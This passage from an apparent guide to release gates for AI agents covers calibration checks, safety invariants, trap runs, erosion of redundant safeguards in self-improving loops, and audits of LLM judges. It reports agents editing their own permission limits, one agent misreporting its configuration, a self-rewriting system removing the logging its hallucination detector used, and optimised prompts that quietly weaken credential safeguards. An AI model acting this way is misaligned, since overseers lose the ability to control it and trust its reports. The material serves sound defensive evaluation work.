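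Before the correction, 75% of the answers had a confidence of at least 0.7, and 59% of those were right. Afterwards, only 14% reached 0.7, but 91% of those were right. In the invented example, the same correction would turn the candidate's 0.95 into 0.84 and its 0.75 into 0.67. No case would then reach the company's threshold of 0.9, so a person would have to handle all 1,000.

Recalibrating confidence can't add information about which answers are right. Jiang and colleagues studied a system in which several agents propose answers and the most confident one speaks next. With another model, gemma-4-31B-it, the original confidence picked a right answer less often than choosing a valid answer at random would have, by 5.6 percentage points in biology and 11.2 in mathematics. The procedure reduced ECE to 0.008 in biology and 0.001 in mathematics, but AUROC afterwards was only 0.54 and 0.53, where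 0.5 is chance. A gate that checked only ECE would have passed the recalibrated confidence in both subjects.

These corrected figures also show how much a low ECE depends on the choice of bins. For gpt-oss-120b on mathematics, the raw ECE stayed between 0.272 and 0.279 whichever bins the team used. The corrected ECE was 0.008 with equal-width bins and between 0.028 and 0.047 with bins that held equal numbers of answers. A gate should use bins chosen in advance, particularly if its ECE limit is strict.

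A correction fitted to the incumbent may not suit the candidate, so the company should fit a new one on separate data, freeze it before the test, and treat it as part of the candidate.

### Two gates that check calibration

The controller in *Operon-S1* answers closed questions for a biomedical agent, such as which kind of analysis a task needs, and gives each option a probability. On multiple-choice questions, it acts only if the top option has a probability of at least 0.6 and leads the next by at least 0.2. Overconfidence would make it intervene when it should abstain. To replace its parent, a candidate must meet these conditions on every type of question that a simple rule-based program answers correctly at most 95% of the time:

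- The lower confidence bound on its gain in accuracy over its parent is above zero.
- Its ECE is at most 0.10, with ten bins of equal width.
- It is more accurate than the rule-based program, a model trained on the same number of randomly selected examples, and a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer in the training data.

On every type of question, including those the program answers well, the gate also requires at least 200 labelled cases and allows accuracy to fall by at most one point. The share of the candidate's most frequent answer may exceed the share of the most frequent correct answer by at most 20 points. If the model trained on random examples falls more than 5 points below the most-frequent-answer baseline, the gate treats the evidence as insufficient, because a badly trained comparison model is too easy to beat.

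The most-frequent-answer baseline is needed because some answers are far more common than others. In the first round, one kind of analysis was the correct answer in 92% of cases. A candidate that always chose it with a confidence of 0.92 would be 92% accurate and have an ECE of about zero. It would beat its parent, at 26%, and the rule-based program, at 79%. The 20-point limit would not reject it either, because even a share of 100% is only 8 points above 92%.

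An audit found that the first version of the gate could pass a candidate that had learned only how common each answer was. The developers revised the rules before using the gate on any candidate. They then built a candidate that always gives the most frequent answer, and the revised gate rejected it in all 20 configurations they tried.

The revised gate still does not test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On the question about kinds of analysis, a candidate that was right 95% of the time and always stated 0.95 confidence could meet every condition, even though it would never abstain. The published results also need careful reading. On one set of the agent's own cases, ECE on this question fell from 0.449 to 0.015 in a later version, and accuracy rose from 5.6% to 100%. But every case had the same correct answer, so a model that always gave that answer would have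 done equally well.

The developers fit a correction to each candidate's confidence, but a candidate that passes only with the correction cannot enter service. This rule is worth copying because it makes the gate test the uncorrected probabilities, which the software in service uses to control the agent's behaviour.

Sharma (2026), in *Harbormaster*, describes a gate for a system that looks for suspicious ship movements. Its model predicts a numerical observation as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², so calibration means that the errors are as large as the model predicts. The gate calculates

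calibration ratio = mean of (y − μ)² / mean of σ²,

where y is the observed value. The ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.2, which allows typical errors from about 11% smaller to 10% larger than predicted. The candidate also needs an AUROC of at least 0.85 for separating anomalies from normal behaviour, and a mean *continuous ranked probability score* of at most 1.0. That score is a proper scoring rule for numerical predictions, and its limit is in the units of y. The rule is conjunctive, so all three conditions must hold.

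The ratio alone would be a weak check, because it compares two averages. Suppose a model predicts a variance of 1 for half of the cases and 4 for the rest, but the mean squared errors are 4 and 1 respectively. The ratio is 1, although the model is most certain where it is least accurate. The proper scoring rule penalises this mistake, though a loose limit might still let the model pass.

No trained model has been through the gate. Sharma has tested it only in synthetic drills whose test sets ensure that the candidate passes. In the first drill, the observations come from the candidate's own predicted distributions, so the ratio of 0.9955 is not evidence about a real model. That candidate passed despite a bug that appeared only in live use. A later comparison with the incumbent on the same inputs caught the bug.

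### How a new version changes calibration

When developers turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant, its accuracy often improves while its calibration worsens. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised ECE by 0.131. Adding assistants' usual chat format raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 0.027. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the two changes together raised accuracy from 67.7% to 73.0%, but ECE rose from 0.043 to 0.242 and the Brier score worsened from 0.171 to 0.246.

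Further training doesn't always harm calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, restored calibration that reinforcement learning had degraded. But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. The training data may explain the difference, because the first paper trained on the tasks it tested, including questions about the model's own answers, while the second used general instruction datasets. In the second paper, *label smoothing*, which stops training from pushing the probability of each example answer all the way to 1, reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy. Reinforcement learning can also help. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025)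 rewarded a model according to its own confidence and improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without harming accuracy.

A new prompt may also change calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately, but not when they reasoned first. A candidate therefore needs a calibration test even if its only change is an instruction to think step by step.

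A company that replaces the model behind its agent will usually have to measure calibration itself, because the developer's published results are unlikely to cover it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They present this as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases.

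### Obtaining confidence from an agent that states none

If the company can see the probability a model assigns to each word, it can multiply these to get the probability of the whole answer, usually adjusting for length. This works best for short answers with one correct wording. For longer answers, the company can run the agent several times, group the answers by meaning and use the share that agree as the confidence.

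The company can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried three ways of asking: a true-or-false question, with the probability of "true" as the confidence; a percentage; and a scale of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B in the chat format, ECE was 0.11 with the true-or-false question, 0.41 with the percentage and 0.45 with the phrases. The models rated every option of each multiple-choice question, so these figures may not carry over to an agent that rates only its own answer. Still, because ECE can vary this much with the method, a gate must use the same method for both versions.

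The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the method. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, so a company can try this before considering retraining.

The confidence that a gate tests must be for the answer the customer receives. In the main experiment by Jiang and colleagues, each agent first gave an answer with a confidence, and the chosen agent then wrote a message for the others. In 20.4% of cases, that message contained a different answer, so a gate that scored the first answer would have tested a confidence that no longer applied.

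### When to leave the check out

Calibration should not be a required check if nobody uses the agent's confidence. If a person reviews every answer, or the agent acts the same way whatever its confidence, a calibration limit can reject good candidates without preventing any harm. The company should confirm that the agent doesn't express confidence to customers in words, such as "I'm certain" or "this may be wrong", because customers will act on those words. If software uses confidence only to rank cases for review, AUROC is the relevant measure and the exact confidence values don't matter.

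The check also needs enough cases that can be reliably marked right or wrong. Many open-ended answers are partly right, and a yes-or-no verdict discards much of what matters about them. If the judge giving the verdicts is too lenient, the candidate will look more accurate and less overconfident than it is. In these situations, the company can report calibration without letting it decide promotion, and should avoid any rule that lets the agent act alone because its confidence is high.

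## Safety invariants: conditions that no gain can offset

A *safety invariant* is a condition that every promoted version must meet, whatever it gains elsewhere. For example, a company may accept slightly worse calibration in exchange for a higher success rate, but it will not accept an agent that pays refunds to the wrong people, however many other tasks that agent solves. In Lonkar's acceptance rule, a safety invariant would be one of the mandatory checks.

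*An Engaging Undergraduate Intro to Model Checking in Software Engineering Using TLA+* (2024) teaches invariants using the example of a microwave oven, which must never radiate while its door is open. Students run a *model checker*, a program that searches the states a modelled system can reach. It finds that the rule is broken when the user presses start with the door open. After the students change the model so that the oven starts only with the door closed, the checker finds another unsafe sequence.

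*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that use tools, defines a *safety property* as a condition for which every violation is detectable after finitely many steps of a run and cannot be undone by later steps. One example is "the agent never refunds the wrong customer", since a violation can be established from the log up to the wrong refund. "The agent eventually answers every customer" is not a safety property, because a customer who is still waiting may still get an answer. A gate has only finite logs to check, so the company should add a deadline to the second condition, such as one hour.

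### Conditions that a program can check exactly

A program can check some invariants exactly, while the company can only estimate others from a sample of the agent's behaviour. The table gives examples for the invented support agent.

| Condition | Check | Exact or sampled |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has only the approved tools | Compare its tool list with the approved list | Exact |
| No refund above $100 without a person's approval | The payment software refuses it | Exact |
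| Every order update has the required fields | Validate each update against the schema | Exact |
| The written refund rules are unchanged | Compare the text with the approved copy | Exact |
| The agent never promises a refund that the rules forbid | Read or score a sample of conversations | Sampled |
| The agent never talks a customer out of a valid claim | Read or score a sample of conversations | Sampled |

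Like the mechanical checks that outrank the judge in Wahi's system, the exact checks do not depend on a language model's opinion. The coding agent in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) has three. Before the agent touches a file, the first check works out where the path really leads and rejects it if that is outside the project folder. The second refuses edits to any file the agent has not read in the current session, and compares fingerprints of the content to detect changes made by someone else. The third is a permission check, which then allows the action, denies it or asks for approval.

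These checks are much weaker if the agent can edit them. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) concludes that an agent's *harness* (the scaffold around its model) must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. Even ordinary requests can lead an agent to change its own limits. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) describe a user who asked an agent to create a file where it had no permission to write. The agent added the folder to its own list of writable locations and then created the file. In later tests without protection, a GPT-5.6 model saved a forbidden change to its own limits on 25 of 72 requests. Some requests named the setting, and others described only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi.

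Hossain and Mahmud then added a check to the tool that writes the agent's configuration file. The check refuses forbidden changes to six protected settings, even when the owner asks for them in a conversation. In 167 test cases with two models, the agents attempted a forbidden change in 65, and the check blocked them all. The code guarantees this result, but only for changes made through this tool. An agent that can run shell commands could rewrite the file directly.

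A guarantee may also cover only the software's own records. The guard in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026) compares a tool's actual effects with its declared effects. It removes undeclared effects from the agent's record, so they cannot influence later decisions. But the guard acts after the tool has run and may already have sent an email or moved money, so irreversible actions need a check beforehand.

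Exact checks can have bugs too. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, tests that each checker rejects deliberately broken models of the system. The central invariant is that no action reaches the outside world without a valid single-use token from the control software. An exhaustive check confirms this for all 291 reachable states of a small model. When Soni breaks the model so that an action can go ahead without a token, the checker finds the shortest violation, which takes four steps. Soni also replays recorded runs through the model to catch differences between the model and the real code. The system may tighten its own policy automatically, but a person must approve any loosening. This is one developer's account of a self-built system, and the exhaustive check covers only a simplified model of it.

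A check that once worked can start passing everything, even though nobody changed it, because the material it examines has changed. Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a check *hollow*. Hollow checks are easy to miss because they don't draw complaints, as rejecting good work would. Rerunning the check on deliberately broken examples would expose the problem. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their own checks on 209 such examples, the checks wrongly accepted none. The team says the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 1.8%, because a sample with no errors cannot prove that the rate is zero.

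### What zero violations can show

Suppose an agent violates an invariant with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n above about 30, this is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a violation | Violation rate still possible at 95% confidence |
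|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The invented candidate took no forbidden action in 300 trap runs, so a rate of up to about 1.0% is still possible. If the company's limit is 0.5%, the candidate needs 598 clean runs in total to meet it. Halving the limit roughly doubles the number of runs needed. If the company allows one violation, it needs 947 runs to show a rate below 0.5%.

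Whether 1.0% is tolerable depends on how often customers create similar situations. If the company handles 50,000 conversations a month and 2% of them resemble the trap runs, the agent will face about 1,000 such situations and, at a rate of 1.0%, take about ten forbidden actions a month. The company might accept ten rude replies, but it should block payments to the wrong person in the payment software, which doesn't require estimating a failure rate from samples.

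The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. If the company's 300 runs were 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the agent always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the company would have only 30 observations and the bound would be 9.5%. Repeating scenarios is still useful if the agent's behaviour varies, but it does not replace testing new ones.

As with task tests, reusing cases weakens the evidence. If the candidate fails a trap run and the company adds a sentence to the prompt to prevent that failure, the company needs fresh cases to test the revised candidate.

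### Trap cases that resemble real use

A test with no violations bounds the violation rate only for situations like those tested. Trap cases that just reword the agent's rules can therefore mislead, as Hossain and Mahmud's results show. When the prompt listed the six protected settings and told the GPT-5.6 model not to change them, it made no forbidden changes on 36 requests that named a setting, compared with 17 without the instruction. On requests that only described a goal, it made 10 forbidden changes with the instruction and 8 without it. When the instruction instead described the forbidden effects without naming the settings, the model made no forbidden changes on requests that described a goal, but 19 on those that named a setting.

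A company that tested either instruction only with requests that shared its vocabulary would have seen a perfect score. Combining the two instructions reduced the violations but did not eliminate them. The exact rates are uncertain because the experiment used only six wordings of each type, repeated several times, but the pattern appeared in both runs of each instruction. Real customers rarely use the wording of a company's internal rules, so trap cases should start from real conversations, especially those where the incumbent came close to a violation.

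The cases should also cover different kinds of violation. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) distinguishes between using an unauthorised tool, accessing a protected record and disclosing information to someone who should not have it. For example, an agent might use the right tool on the right customer's record and then mention that customer's address to someone else.

The invented company should record attempted violations as well as completed ones. Hossain and Mahmud tested an agent on six hostile pages meant to trick it into a harmful action, and none succeeded. But the agent never attempted a harmful action, so the software that was supposed to block one was never tested. If the company's payment software blocked 12 forbidden refunds during the 300 trap runs, the count of zero completed violations would be evidence about the software, but the agent would have failed 12 times.

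A trap test should use logs of tool calls and changed records where it can, because an agent's own account of what it did is not reliable evidence. One agent in Hossain and Mahmud's tests claimed the opposite of what its configuration file showed. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found safety failures in all 14 combinations of model and harness that it tested on 128 cases, although all of them were good at their tasks. Agents that explicitly recognised a risk were less likely to fall for an attack, but they often failed to refuse or to undo the damage.

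### How a gate loses overlapping safeguards

A company often writes several rules against the same harm, so that one still works if another fails. In a self-improving loop, this redundancy can disappear without any visible increase in harm. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measured this effect in 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules.

Their main environment is a set of simulated apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. An assistant keeps notes with login details for several users. In the trap tasks, the note for an app holds another person's working login, which the task does not require. A program flags any use of that person's account. The assistant starts with four written safeguards:

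- *Owner labels*: each note names the person it belongs to.
- *Login check*: the assistant may use a login from its notes only if it matches the requester's own.
- *Account check*: after logging in, it confirms that the account is the requester's.
- *General rule*: it must never act on another person's account.

In the second environment, an agent clears old entries from a simulated operations service and must not delete any that are still in use. It also has four safeguards, including asking the owner before deleting.

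So and colleagues measured the harm for all 16 combinations of safeguards in each environment. The next table shows how often agents misused a login in 40 trap runs with some of these combinations. The loops mainly used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other columns show results for another model with the same safeguards.

| Safeguards left | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3-30B | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
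|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Owner labels and login check | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Owner labels only | 0% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Login check only | 2.5% | 57.5% | 5% | 0% |
| None | 47.5% | 60% | 60% | 70% |

With DeepSeek, either the owner labels or the login check is enough protection on its own. Deleting only one of them has almost no visible effect, and So and colleagues call such a deletion *masked*. They count a version as protected if it causes harm in at most 5% of trap tasks, and define its *margin* as the smallest number of deletions that would leave it unprotected. The starting assistant has a margin of 2. A masked deletion can reduce the margin while the measured harm stays near zero.

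A small audit is unlikely to detect new harm if the new version is still protected. A protected version causes harm in at most 5% of trap tasks, so its rate of new harm is also at most 5%. An audit of four independent trap tasks would detect that harm with a probability of at most 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19. Most loops had about four trap tasks in each batch of 40. In practice, the rate of new harm after deletions that left the assistant protected was only 1.6%, which four tasks would reveal about 6% of the time. Detecting a new harm rate of 0.8% four times out of five would take about 200 trap tasks.

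A larger audit measures the harm more precisely, but it cannot detect the lost safety margin, because the new version is safe with the current model and the audit never tests what would happen if another safeguard failed.

### Deletions by chance and deletions that pay

Of the 411 loops, 393 were stress tests in which the proposal in each round was to delete a randomly chosen remaining safeguard. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the instructions freely. The table shows five of the gate rules in the simulated apps, with six stress loops each. The last column shows how often the final versions misused a login when Qwen3-30B replaced DeepSeek.

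| Gate | Trap runs used by the gate | Loops that lost protection | Mean final margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | none | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, with a veto on new harm in the batch | about 4 per batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, with a large harm audit | 120 per version | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, with a test of each safeguard's removal | 30 per safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
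| McNemar's test at 5% | none | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

In this environment, deleting a safeguard had little effect on task success, so most of the greedy gate's decisions depended on chance. It accepted 48% of proposed deletions, and four of its six loops ended with no safeguards at all. Deleting them did not improve task success, as the final versions solved 35.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the starting version. McNemar's test accepted only 4% of deletions, but it also rejected most small improvements. A loop using McNemar's test can still lose its safeguards by chance over a long run. In the team's simulation, the probability of losing protection was 19% within 64 rounds and 77% within 200.

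*HarnessX* (2026) reports a similar cumulative effect on task performance. Its gate rejected any edit that broke a previously solved task. Five edits of the same type passed, and the sixth caused a visible 14% regression, although no single edit had violated the rule.

McNemar's test offers much less protection when a safeguard makes tasks harder. In one version of the operations service, the agent had only three steps to finish a task, and checking with the owner took one of them. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and all of them with none. Many safeguard deletions passed McNemar's test because they did raise task success. Loops using DeepSeek lost protection in four of six runs, and loops using GPT-6.1 Sol lost it in all six.

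A standardised effect describes both situations. Let g be a deletion's average gain in task success, σ the standard deviation of the difference on a single task, and n the number of tasks. Then

z = g√n / σ,

and a one-sided test at the 5% level accepts the deletion with a probability of roughly Φ(z − 1.645), where Φ is the normal distribution function. A deletion with no effect has z = 0 and passes about 5% of the time. If a deletion does raise task success, z grows with √n, so a larger batch makes acceptance more likely.

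Larger batches here let the gate delete safeguards that reduce task success by smaller amounts, although larger batches are usually safer because they reduce chance errors. So and colleagues controlled how much the safeguard, asking the owner, reduced task success by having the owner leave some requests unanswered. When the reduction was 15 percentage points, loops with 20 tasks per batch stayed protected in all six runs, and loops with 40 tasks lost protection in all six. Much of this difference arises because McNemar's test requires at least five wins, and deleting the safeguard wins about 3 tasks out of 20 but 6 out of 40.

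With 120 tasks per batch, loops lost protection in five of six runs even when the safeguard lowered the score by only 3 points. With 40 tasks per batch, no run lost protection at that reduction. But the larger batches contained repeated tasks, and counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances across this setting and a similar one. These results are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact score reduction at which protection fails. A company should require the safeguard regardless of any gain in score. Using small batches instead would make all its other decisions less reliable.

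### Harm after a change of model

The loss of margin matters when something else changes, such as the model. In one loop, the gate vetoed any deletion that caused new harm in its batch of tasks. Three deletions in a row showed no new harm in the batch, so the gate accepted them, which left only the login check. The final version misused a login in 2.5% of trap runs with DeepSeek, but in 57.5% when So and colleagues gave the same instructions to Qwen3-30B.

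The owner labels were the main safeguard for Qwen3-30B. Versions that kept the labels and at least one other safeguard misused a login in 2 of 200 runs, while versions without the labels did so in 89 of 200. The two safeguards were interchangeable for DeepSeek but not for Qwen3-30B, the weaker model.

A company might cause this problem by sending easy requests to a cheaper model, but it is less clear that upgrading to a better model would. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary tasks in this environment, so few companies would choose it. With GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, versions that were still protected under DeepSeek did only 2.5 percentage points more harm on average if they came from gates other than McNemar's test.

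### Two ways to keep the safeguards

The less demanding remedy is to freeze the safety text and let the loop edit everything else. In four loops where a language model rewrote the instructions freely, So and colleagues restored the original safety text before each evaluation. The final versions solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, more than those from any other group of free-rewriting loops. They did no harm with DeepSeek and misused a login in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. In the three-step operations service, freezing only the instruction to ask the owner kept all six loops protected, but the resulting versions' task success rate was about 5 percentage points lower than that of the greedy gate's versions.

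Freezing text requires the company to know which text matters. One loop kept all the frozen text but added a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks. Logs and monitoring code also need protection. In an example cited by So and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, removed the logging that its hallucination detector relied on.

The other remedy is to test each new version with one safeguard removed at a time. The gate accepts the version only if it stays protected after each removal. In the simulated apps, this kept all six stress loops protected with no loss of task success, but took 1,228 extra trap runs in total. In the three-step operations service, all six loops also stayed protected, but the final versions solved 35 percentage points fewer tasks than the greedy gate's, because the rule kept safeguards that reduce task success along with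 the essential one.

The removal test can also pass harmful versions because its sample is small. Each reduced version had 30 trap runs and could pass with one harmful result, so a version with a true harm rate of 10%, twice the limit, would pass 18% of the time. The test also checks whole safeguards, so it may miss a change in wording. In all three loops that used the test with free rewriting, the login check ended up weaker.

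For most companies, freezing is the better starting point. It adds almost no overhead, and the company can add the removal test for safeguards that the loop must be able to edit.

### How far the evidence goes

Both environments had a single kind of harm and four safeguards, and most loops contained planted deletions. The study shows how gates respond to such deletions, but not how often real optimisers propose them. Strong models also avoid some harms without being told to. When So and colleagues deleted the rule that DeepSeek must get confirmation before changing an order in a simulated shop, the model still asked before all 136 changes.

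The team registered 177 predictions. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims held. Of the other seven, three results went in the predicted direction but fell short of the registered threshold, two effects were stronger than predicted, and two harm-detection gates protected less well than predicted.

One of those two failures shows that a small audit can miss the loss of a safeguard. The team built a version of the operations service without redundancy, so that only one safeguard could stop each kind of trap. They predicted that a veto on new harm in the batch would keep every loop protected, but five of six loops lost protection. Each batch had about four trap tasks, and often none were of the kind that the deleted safeguard was meant to stop. With an audit of 120 trap runs per version, all six loops kept all their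 safeguards.

The team had also expected deletions in the simulated apps to pass because they raised task success. When that effect did not appear in a second sample, the team changed its explanation to deletion by chance. The batch-size result is more reliable because the team fixed its predictions before running those loops.

### Checking that a safeguard still works

Confirming that a safety rule is still in the prompt does not show that it still works. Kumar, Talreja and Jha argue this in *Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant* (2026), a workshop paper on agents that edit their own harnesses. As So and colleagues describe it, the paper's *semantic floor* requires an edited safety gate to behave like a reference gate.

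In one of So and colleagues' experiments, a language model reworded an account check that had applied after every login, so that it applied only when the owner of a note was uncertain or clearly someone else. A search for the rule would still have found it. But when the reworded check was the assistant's only safeguard, DeepSeek misused a login in 63% of trap runs, compared with 38% for the original wording.

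A floor has to test the safeguard separately to catch such a change, because other safeguards can hide the weakness in a test of the whole assistant. So and colleagues simulated a floor that required only that each new version stay protected as a whole. Under DeepSeek, no version became unprotected, but the margin settled at 1. After 64 rounds, the projected misuse under Qwen3-30B was 34%, compared with 13% for an error-free version of the removal test.

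Testing every safeguard separately can still miss harm that comes from other text. So and colleagues ran GEPA three times on the assistant, scoring only task success, and all three final versions kept the credential rules word for word. In two of them, however, GEPA had rewritten the notes template to tell the assistant to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the rules and did no harm. Qwen3-30B misused a login in 2 of 40 runs with one version and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original. These are small numbers from only three GEPA runs, but comparing the safety text would not have found the problem. *HarnessRisk* also found that models' safety rankings changed markedly between harnesses. A company that changes the model should therefore repeat the trap runs on the complete agent, even if every safeguard is unchanged.

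## Audit error rates: how often the judge passes what it should fail

In the invented support example, human reviewers re-examined 200 of the candidate's answers that the judge had passed and overturned 9. The *audit error rate*, the share of the judge's passes that a reference evaluation overturns, was 4.5%. A gate can set a limit on this rate, such as 5%, and count the judge's score only if the audit shows that the judge meets it.

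### Drawing the sample

To run the audit, the company lists every answer the judge has passed and draws 200 at random. It should mix in some answers that the judge failed, because reviewers who know that the judge passed everything may hesitate to fail anything. Reviewers assess the answers against the same requirements as the judge, without seeing its verdicts or knowing which version wrote each answer. The company then counts how many of the 200 the reviewers failed.

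The company has to draw the passes it audits at random if it wants to use the error count to estimate mistakes among the remaining passes. Cases on which several judges disagree are worth checking for mistakes, but the company can't count them as part of the random sample. It also has to follow up cases without a verdict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, one judge's safety filter refused a disproportionate share of the answers that violated those rights, so an audit of only its completed verdicts would have missed many of the most important cases.

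As with the trap runs, the true rate could be higher than the measured one. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate p at which nine or fewer reversals would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ<sub>k=0…9</sub> C(200, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>200−k</sup> = 0.05.

The solution is p = 7.7%, so the audit hasn't shown that the judge meets a 5% limit, even though the measured rate is below 5%. With 200 passes, the audit would have shown this only if the reviewers had overturned four or fewer. A judge with a true rate of 5% would have four or fewer reversals only 2.6% of the time, but five or fewer 6.2% of the time.

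### What an audit plan lets through

Manufacturers face a similar problem when they inspect a sample to decide whether to accept or return a whole delivery. They describe an inspection plan by its *operating-characteristic curve*, which gives the chance of acceptance at each true defect rate. The table gives points on the curves for two plans that each audit 200 passes. One allows up to four reversals, and the other allows up to ten because it only compares the measured rate with the 5% limit.

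| True share of passes that are wrong | Chance of acceptance, at most 4 reversals | Chance of acceptance, at most 10 reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 3% | 28% | 96% |
| 4% | 10% | 82% |
| 5% | 3% | 58% |
| 6% | 1% | 34% |
| 8% | under 0.1% | 7% |

The looser plan accepts the invented judge, but it would also accept a judge with a true rate of 6% about a third of the time. The stricter plan rarely accepts a 6% judge, but it rejects a 3% judge in 72% of audits, although 3% is well within the limit. Only a larger sample improves both figures. If the company audited 1,000 passes and allowed at most 38 reversals, it would accept the 3% judge about 94% of the time and a 5% judge about 4% of the time.

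### High agreement can hide wrong passes

A low audit error rate does not prove that the judge can recognise a bad answer, because there may be few bad answers to recognise. Suppose reviewers check all of a judge's verdicts on 1,000 answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers pass | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Reviewers fail | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

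The judge passed 40 of the 50 bad answers, even though it agreed with the reviewers on 94% of all answers and only 4.1% of its passes were wrong. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the reviewers on 95%, because only 5% of the answers were bad.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns that common agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa also depend on how rare the bad answers are. It recommends balanced accuracy, which gives good and bad answers equal weight by averaging the share of good answers the judge passes (98% here) and the share of bad answers it fails (20%). This judge scores 59%, compared with 50% for a judge that passes everything. A related measure, *Youden's J*, is the sum of the two shares minus 1. It is 0.18 here, compared with 0 for a judge that passes everything and 1 for a perfect judge.

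J also determines how much of a real change appears in the judge's pass rates. If each of the judge's error rates is the same for both versions, the difference between their pass rates is J times the true difference. Suppose the next candidate gives 150 bad answers in 1,000 instead of 50. The judge's pass rate would fall from 97.0% to 95.2%, so a 10-point loss would appear as a drop of less than 2 points.

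To estimate these shares, the company also has to audit the judge's fails. A random sample of 200 verdicts would contain only about six fails, so it is better to sample passes and fails separately and weight the results by how common each is. In the table, the company could audit 200 passes and all 30 fails. If reviewers overturned 8 of the 200 passes, the company would estimate that about 39 of the 970 passed answers were bad. The judge caught another 10, so its catch rate would be about 10 out of 49, or 20%.

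Some real judges are as lenient as this one. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it, and the labels for five of those six took an estimated 200 person-hours. Most of the judges passed over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would still agree with people 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge.

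Judging is easier when there is a known result to compare with. In *Grading the Grader* (2026), on agents that analyse data, a language-model grader passed 70 of 72 correct answers and no wrong ones. Even so, with only 70 passes and no reversals, the audit error rate could be as high as 4.2%. Fixed rules need an audit too. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), one group of rules had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.33, which means they flagged nothing wrongly but missed two thirds of what they should have flagged.

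An audit should also check how the gate uses the judge's verdict. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the checks on an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic gate failed none of 100 test conversations in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It did not use the judge's scores, so a better judge would have changed nothing until the team connected it to the gate. The judge did detect some faults. In a set of 220 conversations, 114 of its notes described faults in the cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order, but it filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its rubric had no category for them.

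### Why a new candidate needs its own audit

The company can't assume that the judge's error rate on the incumbent also applies to the candidate. A new prompt can change the length, tone and layout of the answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including length bias, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them. The candidate may also make new kinds of mistakes that the judge is worse at spotting.

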